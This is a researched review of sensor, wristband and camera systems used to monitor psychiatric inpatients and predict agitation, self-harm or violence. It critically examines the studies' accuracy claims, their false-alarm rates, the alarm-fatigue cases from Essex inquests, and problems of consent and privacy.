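The group's published measurements with radio tags come from the 2021 study, which did not test the tags on people. Tao and colleagues fixed a tag to a stationary object in the middle of an empty room to represent a patient lying in bed. They placed two readers at each of the 120 possible pairs of 16 positions and trained several models to predict signal strength from the distances. The best model, a decision tree, had a mean absolute error of 0.01 on readings that ranged from about 67 to 87.

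That near-perfect figure is only for predicting signal strength, which was easier than it sounds. In the published results, the value for each pairing is the stronger of two single-position readings. The same few numbers recur throughout the 120 rows, so a model tested on some of those rows had probably seen nearly all the answers in training. The result helps an engineer decide where to hang a reader in that room, but it isn't evidence about heart rate, which nobody measured.

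The main practical problem was range. The manufacturer designed the readers to work at up to 5 m, but the researchers chose an antenna type that can read a tag at any angle, because patients turn over and walk about. They report that the readers could not detect a tag more than 1.5 m away with this antenna, although their data table lists readings out to 2.55 m. The room measured roughly 4 m by 3 m. The researchers concluded that the system would suit bedrooms for up to four patients better than an open ward.

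For the forecasts, the 2022 paper says only that the framework "can be evaluated" on two public datasets: MIMIC-III, which holds intensive-care records, and MHEALTH, which holds the volunteer recordings used in *FedStack*.

### Is David a real patient?

The one patient in the 2022 paper is David, a 47-year-old man who has post-traumatic stress disorder from a car crash that killed his closest friend. He has intrusive memories, panic attacks and a quick temper, and staff have seen him become aggressive on the general ward. They move him to a special ward fitted with the tags and readers, where the software plots his heart rate, breathing and activity next to a three-hour forecast.

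Shaik and colleagues describe this in the past tense, as fact, and their abstract refers to a patient "treated with" the system. But they mention no consent, ethics approval or dates, and they don't say what happened to him next or whether staff acted on a forecast. A year later, the state health service's account of the project, Clinical Excellence Queensland's *A non-touch approach using AI to assist nursing intermittent visual observations* (2023), described a laboratory prototype with stationary tags, and sending vital signs to a tablet was still only planned.

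David is therefore most likely a hypothetical example, though the paper is unclear on this. Even if he was real, he is one man with no reported outcome, so his case can't show how often the forecasts were right.

### Later work, up to 2026

The group's later work focused more on the software than on the tags. In *PDRL*, Shaik, Tao and colleagues (2023) used a more elaborate network to forecast heart rate, breathing and temperature for ten people. They then trained a separate software agent for each vital sign to choose an alert level from the predicted value. The agents learned by trial and error and were rewarded for choosing the level that matched the Modified Early Warning Score, a scale hospitals use to spot patients who are becoming physically ill. A journal version appeared in September 2025.

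Another 2025 paper, *AI-driven multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for real-time monitoring of physiological signals* (Shaik, Tao and colleagues), returned to current vital signs. It tested similar agents on two public datasets, neither from psychiatric inpatients, and listed predicting future vital signs among the remaining challenges. The recordings in one of those datasets, PPG-DaLiA, are too short to test the 2022 forecast. Checking a single three-hour forecast takes 75 minutes of input and 180 minutes of follow-up, or 255 minutes in all. PPG-DaLiA holds about 150 minutes of wristband data from each of fifteen people, according to *Log Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2024), a machine-learning paper that uses the same recordings.

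The group has also worked on making its models easier to question. In *QXAI* (2023), Shaik and colleagues warn that opaque models can force clinicians into "blind leaps of faith", and they propose showing how much each input contributed to a prediction. A nurse who saw a heart rate of 115 forecast for 5 pm would learn from such a list only that, say, the last hour's readings had raised the forecast, and she would still have to find out what was wrong with the patient.

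As of late 2026, the group does not appear to have published a test of the system on psychiatric inpatients. No title listed in Shaik's doctoral thesis, *Revolutionizing healthcare with federated reinforcement learning* (2023), or in his university's record of his publications up to 2025 suggests one. The thesis names "predictive vital sign monitoring" as a direction for future work.

### From a radio signal to an incident

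For the system to warn of self-harm or violence, four inferences have to hold in turn:

radio signal → vital sign now → vital sign in three hours → agitation → self-harm or violence

The step from signal to vital sign has the best support, because the Cornell researchers demonstrated it. In one of their studies, which Tao and colleagues describe, a tag near the heart tracked heartbeat, breathing and upper-body movement in people at rest, and software classified the movements correctly 91% of the time. Agitated patients are harder to monitor because they move, and movement disturbs the signal enough that the Cornell group wrote a separate paper on reducing the interference. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about monitoring several patients who are walking around. Patients can also take off a tagged shirt or step out of range, for instance into a bathroom, which the researchers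 note is one of the isolated places where inpatient suicides tend to happen.

No published evidence shows that this system can use current readings to predict a patient's heart rate three hours ahead. A fair test would compare the forecast with two guesses that need no neural network: that the heart rate will stay the same, and that it will match the same hour yesterday. Much of what changes a heart rate happens after the software makes its forecast. Readings from 12.45 to 2 pm can't reflect an argument, a phone call with bad news or a game of table tennis at 4.30 pm.

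Even a low MAE could be misleading. A model that minimises MAE predicts the middle value of what usually follows, so it tends to miss anything that happens less than half the time. Suppose a patient's heart rate at 5 pm is 75 on nineteen days out of twenty and 130 on the twentieth, when he is highly distressed, and that nothing in the earlier readings distinguishes that day. Forecasting 75 every day gives the lowest MAE, only 2.75 beats per minute, but staff would get no warning on the day he is distressed.

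Inferring agitation from a fast heart rate is harder still, because many other things raise heart rate, most obviously exercise. Shaik and colleagues say that the heart rate and breathing in David's charts fluctuated with his physical activity. The activity classifier could help, since software that has detected a patient running can discount a fast pulse, but this works only for current readings, not for a forecast three hours ahead.

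Other causes of a raised heart rate don't show in a patient's movements. Some antipsychotics, including clozapine, commonly raise the resting heart rate. So does alcohol withdrawal, which is most likely in the first days after admission and can be a medical emergency. Beta blockers, which some psychiatric patients take for anxiety or restlessness, slow the heart and could hide a rise.

Fear may be the hardest to tell apart from anger. A patient who is frightened of another patient or having a panic attack like David's can have the same racing pulse as someone about to hit out. Fear and anger also need different responses. An alert that sent more staff to the room might provoke the violence it was meant to prevent if the patient, like the one HSSIB observed, reacts violently when staff come near. The wristband studies in the next section recorded real incidents alongside heart rate and other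 signals, so they can test this step directly.

The checklist results from Toronto and Kofoedsminde suggest that predicting incidents from agitation would produce many false alarms and many misses, even with perfect knowledge of who was agitated.

The connection is weaker for self-harm. Some people harm themselves to cope with overwhelming feelings, and their pulse may well rise beforehand, but others are withdrawn or numb. A person who has decided to harm themselves may even seem calmer than before. If someone is lying still with a slow pulse, a radio tag's readings won't show whether they are asleep or in despair. Staff who came to rely on the system could take steady readings on the tablet as reassurance and put off a conversation the patient needed.

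Forecasting every 15 minutes adds to the false alarms. Even 80% specificity would mean about 19 a day for each patient.

### Sedation and night-time checks

The researchers make a better case for uses that don't depend on predicting behaviour. Nurses cannot watch everyone. *Improving the Accuracy of mmWave Radar for Ethical Patient Monitoring* points out that looking at a patient for 30 seconds every 15 minutes covers only about 3% of the day, and that entering a bedroom to check that someone is alive can disturb their sleep. Tao and colleagues add that suicides on wards often happen in the evening or at night, when fewer staff are on duty. They suggest alerting a nurse when a patient who seemed to be asleep has left their bed. This would need only movement data, and the nurse would respond by looking in. Many of the alerts would be for people going to the toilet, so the system could disturb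 patients as much as the checks it was meant to improve on. In a 2021 conference poster, *Use of Non-Invasive Technology with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Nursing Observations*, the group proposed that staff respond similarly to a change in vital signs, by going back to the room to see whether the patient was safe.

The case for monitoring vital signs is clearest for heavily sedated patients. Staff may give an agitated patient several doses before any of them works, and some sedatives can slow breathing dangerously, particularly in combination. In the early-warning table in the group's 2025 paper, 9 to 20 breaths a minute is normal and 4 or fewer is in the most urgent category. A system that counted breaths reliably could alert a nurse to this danger directly, without inferring what the patient was thinking or relying on a three-hour forecast.

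Staff may also struggle to examine these patients, because entering a seclusion room can be unsafe or can upset a patient who has only just settled. *Non contact physical health monitoring in mental health seclusion* (2022) reports that a different contactless device led to twelve times as many physical health observations as staff had made before. More frequent checks may not reduce deaths or injuries, but they do address the missing readings that Shaik and colleagues cite as a reason for their design.

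A sedated patient is also close to the best case for the technology, because the patient lies still in a known place with a tag on the abdomen. But the tag registers abdominal movement, not airflow, so it might keep counting breaths in someone whose airway is blocked. The 2022 design also doesn't measure oxygen saturation or level of sedation, which are both in the early-warning table, so staff would still have to check whether the patient could be roused.

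This use would be fairly simple to test. Researchers could compare the tag's breath count with a standard monitor's, first in resting volunteers and then in sedated patients whom nurses were already watching closely. Every minute of breathing would supply a measurement, so researchers would not need to wait for anyone to come to harm.

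## Predicting aggression minutes ahead with wristbands

The Queensland group reported no incidents, so its forecasts can't show whether changes in heart rate or breathing come before violence. For *Wearable Biosensing to Predict Imminent Aggressive Behavior in Psychiatric Inpatient Youths* (Imbiriba, Demirkaya and colleagues, 2023), a team led from Northeastern University in Boston studied 70 autistic children and teenagers in four American psychiatric hospitals. The patients wore a wrist sensor while observers recorded each act of aggression as it happened. A fairly simple statistical model predicted these acts up to three minutes ahead, with a mean AUC of 0.80.

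### What a wristband measures

When someone feels threatened or frustrated, their sympathetic nervous system prepares the body to fight or run away. The heart beats faster, blood pressure rises and the skin sweats. The parasympathetic nervous system slows the heart again once the danger has passed. People don't consciously control either system, and the changes can begin before a person does anything a nurse would notice. They also occur in people who can't put their distress into words, which is why the Boston team began with autistic patients who speak little.

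The team used the Empatica E4, a research wristband that records three kinds of signal:

- Pulse. The band shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which varies as each heartbeat pushes blood through the wrist. Software derives the heart rate from this, along with heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats. Variability tends to fall under stress.
- Skin conductance, also called electrodermal activity. This is how easily a weak electric current passes across the skin, and sweat makes it easier. Only sympathetic nerves control the sweat glands, so skin conductance is the most direct measure of arousal of the three.
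- Movement. The band measures acceleration in three directions, 32 times a second.

A fast pulse can be a reassuring sign. The review *Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Wearable Devices in Pediatric Clinical Care* describes a smartwatch pilot with ten hospitalised patients aged 7 to 10. A heart rate above 129 beats per minute was a sign of playful behaviour, while a lower heart rate together with more light sleep was a sign of disruptive behaviour to come. Medication can affect skin conductance, because some antipsychotics, and some drugs prescribed for their side effects, reduce sweating.

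Movement interferes with wristbands as well as radio tags. *Putting the usability of wearable technology in forensic psychiatry to the test* (de Looff, Noordzij and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers have validated the E4 wristband's measure of heart rate variability only in people who were resting or barely moving. The E4's skin conductance readings can pick up strong, lasting stress, but it is uncertain how well they match readings from reference devices.

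### From 15 patients to 70

The work began with a pilot at one hospital in Maine. Özdenizci, Cumpanasoiu and colleagues (2018), in *Time-Series Prediction of Proximal Aggression Onset in Minimally-Verbal Youth*, recorded about 83 hours of data from 15 autistic patients who spoke little or not at all. They tried to predict whether a patient would attack someone in the next minute. A single model for all the patients had an AUC of 0.69, and separate models for each patient averaged 0.80.

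In the pilot's separate models, wristband data alone gave an average AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.64 when the models used only whether and how recently a patient had been aggressive. The wristband therefore seemed to add a good deal, although each model had been trained on other recordings of the patient it was tested on.

For the 2023 study, Imbiriba and colleagues enrolled 86 new patients and analysed data from 70, aged 5 to 19. Of these, 62 were male, nearly half spoke little or not at all, and 30 had an intellectual disability. Between March 2019 and March 2020, research staff observed them during lessons, therapy, meals and free time for 497 hours over 429 sessions. The observers marked the start and end of each episode in a phone app whose clock matched the wristband's. Pairs of observers coded a fifth of the episodes independently and agreed closely.

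In the main result, aggression means any of three kinds of behaviour. The last column of the table gives the model's AUC for predicting each kind within the next three minutes, in patients whose data was not used to train it.

| Behaviour | Episodes | Median length | AUC, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 3,983 | 2 seconds | 0.78 |
| Tantrums and meltdowns | 2,063 | 10 seconds | 0.69 |
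| Aggression towards others | 619 | 2 seconds | 0.72 |

Only 9% of the 6,665 episodes were aggression towards another person. Episodes averaged about 13 an hour, but a few patients had most of them. One patient had 1,318 episodes of self-injury, a third of all self-injury episodes, while half the patients had two or fewer.

Every 15 seconds, the software summarised the previous one to three minutes of data and estimated the probability of an episode in the next one to three minutes. Its main method was logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

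P(episode) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is an input, such as the average skin conductance over a short period, and each b is a weight learned from the training data. The researchers penalised large weights (ridge regularisation) so that the model would rely less on chance patterns in the training data. They also tried neural networks and support vector machines, which can learn more complicated patterns. A support vector machine had the best single result at three minutes, an AUC of 0.85, but it did poorly in other tests, so the researchers preferred logistic regression.

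### What the 0.80 includes

The model predicted whether an episode of aggression would occur at any point in the next three minutes, although the paper describes it as predicting aggression "3 minutes before it occurred". A flag ten seconds before an outburst counts as correct, so staff would often get much less than three minutes' warning. The researchers didn't test longer horizons because their shortest observation session was too short. Up to three minutes, the choice of horizon made little difference to the performance of logistic regression, whose best AUC was 0.81.

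The AUC of 0.80 also comes from testing the model on patients whose data it was trained on. The researchers used the first 80% of every session for training and the remaining 20% for testing. When they tested the model on patients left out of training, the AUC was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.81). The small drop is encouraging, but this isn't external validation, because the training data came from other patients at the same hospitals.

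A more serious problem is that the model used more than wristband data. It also used the time since the patient's last episode and whether the observers had seen one in that session. Episodes cluster, so this information helps predict aggression even without the wristband. The model also made some decisions during an episode, when it was detecting aggression as much as predicting it. When the researchers removed those decisions and counted the time since the last episode from its end, the AUC fell to 0.75 for known patients and 0.73 for new ones.

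Romani, D'Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Using Wearable Technology to Predict the Occurrence of Severe Behavior Problems*, reviewed 13 studies of this kind and identified the reliance on observers as a major concern. They report that without the observers' information, the best AUC for new patients dropped from 0.82 to 0.56, barely better than guessing. This comparison may be too harsh, because the 0.82 belongs to the support vector machine, and Imbiriba and colleagues found that other methods often did better on wristband data alone. Even so, staff using the published model would need someone to watch each patient and log every episode within seconds, and that person could already see an episode coming without the model.

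### Forty-eight false alarms a day

Imbiriba and colleagues didn't choose a threshold, so they report no sensitivity or specificity. They say clinicians and caregivers would need to help set the balance between correct and false alarms. We can still estimate how many false alarms such a system would produce.

Suppose the software decides whether to raise an alarm every three minutes, or 480 times a day, with 90% specificity. That would be respectable for a test that a doctor orders once, but here it would produce 48 false alarms a day for a patient who has no incidents. On a ward of 20 such patients, there would be 960 a day, or one every minute and a half.

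The next table shows the effect of raising specificity. The last column assumes an AUC of 0.80 and scores that follow bell curves of equal width, as in the first section's example. The figures in its lower rows depend heavily on that assumption.

| Specificity | False alarms per patient per day | False alarms per day, 20 beds | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | 960 | 46% |
| 99% | 4.8 | 96 | 13% |
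| 99.8% | about 1 | 19 | 5% |
| 99.94% | 0.3 | 6 | 2% |

If a nurse only has to look across the day room when an alarm sounds, one false alarm per patient per day might be acceptable, which requires a specificity of 99.8%. If several staff have to go to the patient, even two false alarms per shift across the whole ward would be a lot, and staying at that level requires a specificity of about 99.94%. At either specificity, a model with an AUC of 0.80 would miss at least 19 out of 20 incidents.

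In practice, false alarms would come in runs. A patient who spent half an hour on an exercise bike might set off ten in a row, and a nurse would respond once and ignore the rest, so the number of separate interruptions would be well below 48. But the actual model produces a prediction every 15 seconds, or 5,760 a day, which gives it many more chances to raise a new alarm.

Clinical staff told Özdenizci and colleagues that the benefit of preventing a dangerous episode probably outweighs the harm of a false alarm. That view was reasonable on their unit. If one three-minute period in five contained an episode, slightly more than half the alarms from a model with 90% specificity and 46% sensitivity would be correct. Hatton, a critic of the early results quoted in Learning Disability Today, wanted to know the numbers of false positives and false negatives, and warned that unnecessary interventions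 could distress people and lead to more outbursts.

Sending alerts to the patient is one way to make false alarms less harmful. Sense-IT, a Dutch smartwatch app, does this for forensic outpatients. According to *Development of a Wearable Biocueing App (Sense-IT) Among Forensic Psychiatric Outpatients*, the app first takes 300 heart rate readings to establish the wearer's baseline, then sends a message when the heart rate is more than two standard deviations from it. Someone who gets a mistaken message can ignore it, and nobody restrains them or takes away their leave.

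### Adults in secure units

Adults in secure units differ from the young people in the American study in ways that make prediction harder. Most can speak, so staff can ask them how they feel, and they have far fewer incidents. The best comparison is *Changes in heart rate and skin conductance* (De Looff, Noordzij and colleagues, 2019), a Dutch study in which 100 psychiatric inpatients wore sensor wristbands for five days. Romani and colleagues reported 101 aggressive incidents in the analysis, or about one per patient every five days. The autistic patients in the American study averaged more than one act of aggression towards others every hour. The gap is partly because trained observers record two-second acts that a busy nurse would never write up.

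At the Dutch rate, a model with an AUC of 0.80 and 90% specificity would raise about 500 false alarms for each correct one. At 99.94% specificity, it would still raise about 70. Most of the wards described earlier had lower incident rates, so they would get even more false alarms for each correct one.

De Looff and colleagues studied 100 patients, 36 of whom had at least one aggressive incident. Heart rate, skin conductance level and the number of brief skin conductance peaks all rose significantly during the 20 minutes before an incident. This suggests that the physiology is similar in adults, and that the warning signs may last much longer than three minutes.

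But the researchers started from known incidents and looked backwards. To judge whether the rise is a useful warning, we also need to know how often it happens when no incident follows. Suppose it came before all 101 incidents, but each patient also had two unrelated rises a day from exercise, a difficult phone call or a hot room. Over 500 patient-days there would be 1,000 false alarms, and only about 9% of all alarms would be correct.

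The findings of a British doctoral thesis, *Using remote monitoring to improve prediction and develop understanding of aggression* (Greer, 2021), are consistent with the Dutch study. Forensic inpatients' mood, thoughts of aggression, brief skin conductance peaks and reduced heart rate variability were all associated with physical or verbal aggression up to 40 minutes later. Greer combined wristbands with questionnaires that patients answered several times a day, to catch changes that monthly risk assessments miss, according to the Health Research Authority's summary of the research plan, *Remote monitoring of risk factors for inpatient aggression*.

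If a model could turn these associations into reliable forecasts, the longer horizon would give a nurse time to find out what was wrong. It would also reduce false alarms. With one decision every 20 minutes instead of every three, 90% specificity would produce about seven false alarms per patient per day instead of 48. That is still too many for any forceful response, but perhaps not for a brief conversation.

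A third study, sponsored by the State Hospital, a high-secure hospital in Scotland, was meant to test live monitoring more directly in twelve patients at raised risk of violence. It received ethical approval in February 2019. According to the Health Research Authority's *Can physiological monitoring identify imminent violence in MIO's?*, the researchers would compare E4 recordings with incident reports and security data to see whether the device could alert staff to growing agitation. They do not appear to have published any results.

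### Later tests on acute and dementia wards

The largest recent study of sensors on acute wards predicted symptoms instead of incidents. In *Comprehensive Symptom Prediction in Inpatients With Acute Psychiatric Disorders*, Hong, Kang and colleagues (2024) enrolled 244 patients on four wards in South Korea and analysed data from 191. Wristbands recorded heart rate, movement and location, and trained nurses rated each patient's symptoms about once a week. A neural network used up to four weeks of sensor data to predict whether symptoms had worsened since the last rating.

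The network was right 73% of the time on patients who joined the study later. Symptoms had worsened in 23% to 29% of ratings, depending on the scale, so answering "no worse" every time would have been right about as often. The network still ranked cases better than chance, with an AUC of up to 0.74. But staff can't tell from a rating that has worsened over a week when a patient might hit someone. Sensor data from different wards also formed separate clusters, and the researchers warn that a model from these hospitals may not work elsewhere.

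*Multimodal Detection of Agitation in People With Dementia in Clinical Settings* (Badawi, Elmoghazy and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from a Canadian pilot on dementia wards. The researchers put a newer Empatica wristband on ten patients with severe dementia. They report accuracy of up to 99% and say the system predicted agitation at least six minutes ahead in every patient.

The accuracy figures are for detecting agitation already under way, rather than predicting it. They are probably also inflated. The researchers randomly split each patient's data, using 70% for training and 30% for testing. If they split it minute by minute, one minute of an episode could be in the training data and the next, almost identical minute in the test data.

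The six-minute claim has weaker support. The researchers used nurses' notes and camera footage to establish when each episode began. They then marked by hand, on plots of the signals, the stretch before the episode where the readings had started to change. Anyone who knows when an episode starts can usually find some change in the minutes before it. A proper test would have the software search the whole recording without being given the start times, and count how often it raised an alarm when no agitation followed.

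Romani and colleagues reviewed 13 studies, from a search that ended in March 2025, and none was a trial in which ward staff received live alerts. They call for such trials to find out how many false alarms caregivers will accept and whether the warnings improve outcomes. An earlier review of monitoring technology in inpatient care, *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, found only two papers on wearable sensors. One covered an Israeli hospital that used smartwatches to monitor the movements of patients with psychosis. In the other, nurses gave their opinions of two devices.

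### Patients who can't or won't wear one

*Predicting Inpatient Aggression in Forensic Services Using Remote Monitoring Technology* (Greer, Newbery and colleagues, 2019) reports on discussion groups with 25 nurses from a medium-secure service in south London. The nurses liked the idea of an early warning, particularly for patients who can't say that they are agitated or whose attacks seem to come without warning. They also thought that a signal from the wristband could remind patients to use what they had learned in anger management.

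However, they expected many patients to refuse. One nurse said a device looked like a tracking tag. Others thought patients with paranoia might believe staff were using it to control their minds, and that wearing it could worsen their illness. A patient might accept the band for five days and become too suspicious on the sixth. Because the most settled patients would be the most likely to cooperate, a ward might collect its best data from those who least needed monitoring.

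The nurses also expected patients to ask whether wearing the band would improve their chances of leave. This is a serious problem for consent, because a detained patient who believes that leave depends on wearing a sensor isn't free to refuse, even if staff say wearing it is voluntary.

The nurses worried that patients could harm themselves with parts of the devices or turn an elastic armband into a weapon. A secure unit would have to assess every strap, clasp and charger as it does other items that patients keep.

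Imbiriba and colleagues introduced their wristband gradually, but 8 of the 86 patients they enrolled could not wear it, mostly because they disliked the feeling on their skin or would not cooperate. The results therefore leave out people who may be especially sensitive to their surroundings. In South Korea, patients received about $70 a week to take part and could remove the band whenever they liked. Hong and colleagues excluded 37 people who had too few symptom ratings or had lost more than half their sensor data.

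Continuous monitoring also makes work for staff. *Pain Assessment for Patients with Dementia and Communication Impairment* reports that uninterrupted recording required two E4 bands per patient, swapped daily because the battery and memory ran out. A 20-bed ward would need 40 bands, with 20 swaps a day, and nurses would also spend time persuading patients to wear them.

People in secure care also did not find the bands easy to use. In a 2024 usability trial by de Looff and colleagues, 16 patients and 16 staff from four Dutch medium-security centres each wore four devices for a week at a time. Patients rated the usability of the E4 and its software as poor. The Fitbit and Garmin fitness trackers did better, but no device reached the score at which people usually recommend a product.

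### Self-harm

The American study predicted self-injury in inpatients. Self-injury was the easiest of the three behaviours to predict when the inputs included observers' notes, but aggression towards others was easiest to predict from wristband data alone. The good result for self-injury may therefore be due more to its frequency and repetition than to anything the wristband measured, especially as one patient accounted for a third of the episodes.

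It would be a mistake to apply that result to adults who harm themselves in private, perhaps after hours of distress and only once in a stay. None of the adult studies cited here predicts self-harm from wristband signals. The closest recent work is *Ambulatory Heart Rate Variability Monitoring in Depressed and Suicidal Adolescents* (Scott, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), a feasibility study of adolescents at high risk of suicide in intensive outpatient treatment. It showed that these patients would wear a chest monitor for two to three weeks and that most of the data were usable, but it did not test whether the data could predict anything.

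Researchers would need a long time to collect enough incidents for an adult model. At the rate given earlier of 0.94 self-harm incidents per 100 bed-days, a full 20-bed ward would take about a year and a half to record 100 incidents, even if every patient wore the band day and night.

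## Cameras and radar in patients' bedrooms

Patients can refuse a wristband or take it off. A camera fixed high in the corner of a bedroom can collect data from people who are too unwell or suspicious to wear anything, but it is also harder for them to avoid. The most common system in England is Oxevision. Its maker, Oxehealth, is a spin-out from Oxford University, according to *Oxehealth*, a data protection assessment by Kent and Medway NHS and Social Care Partnership Trust. In 2025 the company renamed itself and the product LIO, though most hospitals and campaigners still use the old names. About 40% to half of England's mental health trusts (the NHS organisations that run its psychiatric hospitals) use the system, depending on the estimate.

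### What the camera does

The fullest public account comes from the Lampard Inquiry, which is examining the deaths of mental health inpatients in Essex between 2000 and 2023. In its *21 July 2026 Transcript* (2026), a nursing director from Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, a trust in the north of England, describes how staff take a reading. A staff member stands outside the bedroom with a tablet and selects the room. The tablet shows clear live video of the patient for up to 15 seconds. If the patient is still, the staff member requests a reading, checks that the patches the software has marked are all on the patient's body, and receives a pulse and a breathing rate.

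Like the wristbands, the camera detects a pulse from small changes in reflected light. It detects breathing from the movement of the chest, and infrared lights let it work in the dark. It works best when someone is lying in bed with some skin showing.

Counsel to the inquiry said Oxevision can measure 50 to 130 heartbeats and 8 to 39 breaths a minute. If a heavily sedated patient's breathing slowed to 4 breaths a minute, which the early-warning table described earlier treats as most urgent, the system couldn't report the rate. Staff would presumably get no reading, as they would if the patient had just rolled over. The software also collects readings in the background and shows staff the averages, which have helped Essex staff to identify sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. But it doesn't alert anyone when a pulse or breathing rate changes.

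The alerts depend on where people are. According to the Lampard Inquiry's *Transcript of Hearing 14 October 2025* (2025), the software can alert staff when a patient:

- stays in a doorway or another specified part of the room
- goes into the bathroom or a blind spot (in Essex, for more than three minutes)
- gets out of bed
- leaves the room, or has someone else come in

During an alert, staff can see up to 15 seconds of blurred live video. Under Essex policy, they must then go to the patient and may reset the alert only after checking in person that the patient is safe.

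The camera also records between these brief views. The server keeps clear video for 24 hours and then overwrites it, unless the trust asks for a copy after an incident.

### Does it predict anything?

The company's published claims are about monitoring patients and prompting staff, not forecasting incidents. In August 2025 England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), published *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units*, a review of the evidence on such cameras. The review found stated uses from only one supplier, which it doesn't name but which is almost certainly Oxehealth. The supplier's materials described technology that helps staff make informed decisions and step in when a situation may be dangerous. They listed fewer self-harm incidents, assaults and falls among the expected benefits.

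The reasoning behind the alerts is the closest thing to a predictive claim. Malcolm and colleagues (2022), in *Economic evaluation of a vision-based patient monitoring and management system*, explain that a long time by a doorway or in a bathroom may indicate self-harm, and that getting out of bed may indicate a risk of falling. The bed alert comes before the fall it is meant to prevent, but a patient who goes into the bathroom to self-harm may already have begun when the bathroom alert sounds. The camera can't see into the bathroom, so the software can detect only that someone has been out of view for three minutes.

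Oxevision detects a person's position, and staff have to work out what that means. It has no risk score, probability or prediction horizon.

### Two hundred alerts a day

A usage report shown to the inquiry covers a month in mid-2024 on Ardleigh, an 18-bed acute ward for women in Essex. The system raised between 159 and 269 alerts a day, or about 9 to 15 per bed. If staff had visited a patient after every alert, they would have made a visit every five to nine minutes, day and night.

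The report doesn't link alerts to incidents, but we can estimate what share of alerts would coincide with self-harm. At the rate used earlier, 0.94 self-harm incidents per 100 bed-days, a full 18-bed ward would have one incident about every six days. Its staff would receive roughly 950 to 1,600 alerts in that time, so even if every incident set one off, at most about one alert in 950 would be for self-harm. With ten times as many incidents, at most about one in 95 would be. Some of the other alerts would be useful for different reasons, such as when someone had entered another patient's room, but most would be for people using the bathroom or standing near a door.

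Depending on the day, staff reset between 59% and 86% of alerts within 15 seconds. The Essex trust's director of strategy told the Lampard Inquiry that there could be good reasons for this, such as a nurse already being with the patient. He accepted that staff might also have been resetting alerts without checking on the patient.

According to the same report, staff on Ardleigh started 35,665 pulse and breathing checks over the month but got a reading from only 9,413. Each check gave them up to 15 seconds of unblurred video of the patient, whether or not it produced a reading. On the busiest day they started 2,219 checks, about 123 per bed, or one every 12 minutes. Many of the checks probably failed because patients were restless, but staff may also have been using the function as a live video feed. The trust's director acknowledged that this was possible and that it was against the trust's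 policy.

In June 2026 the company said that its system had flagged 1,371 incidents of self-harm on Essex wards (Williamson, 2026, *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts*). Some of those alerts may well have saved a life. But we can't calculate the system's sensitivity without the number of incidents it missed, or its PPV without the total number of alerts. Ardleigh alone would produce between 58,000 and 98,000 alerts a year at the rates in the usage report. We also don't know in how many of the 1,371 incidents staff would have reached the patient in time without an alert.

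### Muted alarms and deaths

Some news reports describe Oxevision as "linked to" several deaths, which can mean very different things. In three Essex inquests, the issue was how staff had handled the alarms. Elise Sebastian, who was 16, died in April 2021, two months after the trust introduced the system on her ward. After her death, it emerged that staff had been muting alerts or turning the volume down, and that poor wi-fi had stopped the tablets from working. The other two inquests concerned Michael Nolan and Morgan-Rose Hart, who died within two days of each other in July 2022.

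The trust's director said that staff had turned the volume down so far that nobody could hear an alarm and, in a separate failure, had noticed an alarm but reset it without going to the patient. The trust accepts that, from the start, it should have more closely monitored how staff used the system and the risk of alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding because most alarms need no action.

These cases show that installing an alarm on a ward doesn't guarantee that staff will respond to it. Staff might turn the sound down because there are hundreds of alerts a day, although the director said he didn't know why they had done so on Elise Sebastian's ward. The cases don't show that the technology caused the deaths, or that the patients would have lived without it.

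In a fourth case, Sophie Alderman died in August 2022 while a patient of the same trust. Counsel told the inquiry it would hear that a camera in her room, presumed to be Oxevision, may have caused or worsened severe paranoia. The trust's director agreed that the trust should have foreseen that a camera might trouble some patients.

### What the studies found about self-harm

The main favourable result for self-harm comes from a single study. According to CQC's reviewers, it found 44% fewer self-harm incidents in bedrooms on wards with cameras, and 48% fewer of one particularly dangerous kind. The reviewers call the evidence limited. They drew on 68 documents and 11 interviews, and warn that much of this material came from people with a particular view of the technology. They first reported their findings to CQC in March 2024, before the review was published.

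The figures count only incidents in bedrooms. If some patients responded to the camera by harming themselves in a bathroom or corridor, outside its view, bedroom incidents would fall even though nobody was safer. Some former patients told the reviewers that the cameras could increase or change the risk of self-harm, so researchers need to count incidents across the whole ward.

Malcolm and colleagues used before-and-after studies from one trust, Coventry and Warwickshire, to estimate how much money the system would save. The acute study covered 42 beds for twelve months before installation and twelve months after. In their model, the saving was £272 per patient on acute wards. Most of this came from a 20% reduction in the hours staff spent watching patients one to one, but that reduction was not statistically significant. When they left it out, the model showed no saving, even though it still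 included fewer self-harm incidents and fewer night-time checks.

Results were better on wards for older people with dementia. Night-time falls in bedrooms dropped by 48%, from 1.14 to 0.59 per patient per year, and the modelled saving was £4,591 per patient. A likely reason is that getting out of bed is easy for a camera to detect and often comes just before a fall, whereas going to the bathroom is a poor predictor of self-harm.

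In a before-and-after study, an ordinary improvement can also look like an effect of the technology. In the Swiss checklist trial, severe aggressive incidents fell by 15% on wards that had changed nothing. CQC cites one trust's report that restraint fell by 26% on four psychiatric intensive care units after the trust introduced cameras, but some or all of that fall might also have happened without them.

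The company has also helped trusts make the case for buying its product. The 2019 business case for Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys lists Oxehealth and the trust's director of nursing as co-authors. It included expected savings from fewer incidents and less use of agency staff.

Independent reviewers have been less positive. According to Democracy for Sale's *Is it safe?*, the National Institute for Health and Care Research reviewed surveillance technology on psychiatric wards at NHS England's request and included nine studies of Oxevision. NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* quotes the review's conclusion that current evidence does not support using these technologies to improve safety or care, or to cut costs. Nobody has yet tested the cameras well enough to know whether they prevent self-harm.

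### Better sleep, and the risk of staying outside

Staff describe benefits that have little to do with preventing incidents. At Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys, where hourly rounds at night can disturb patients' sleep, staff can take readings through the camera instead if a patient on general observation agrees. They also use the camera when they can't safely examine a patient who is in seclusion or has been injected with sedatives.

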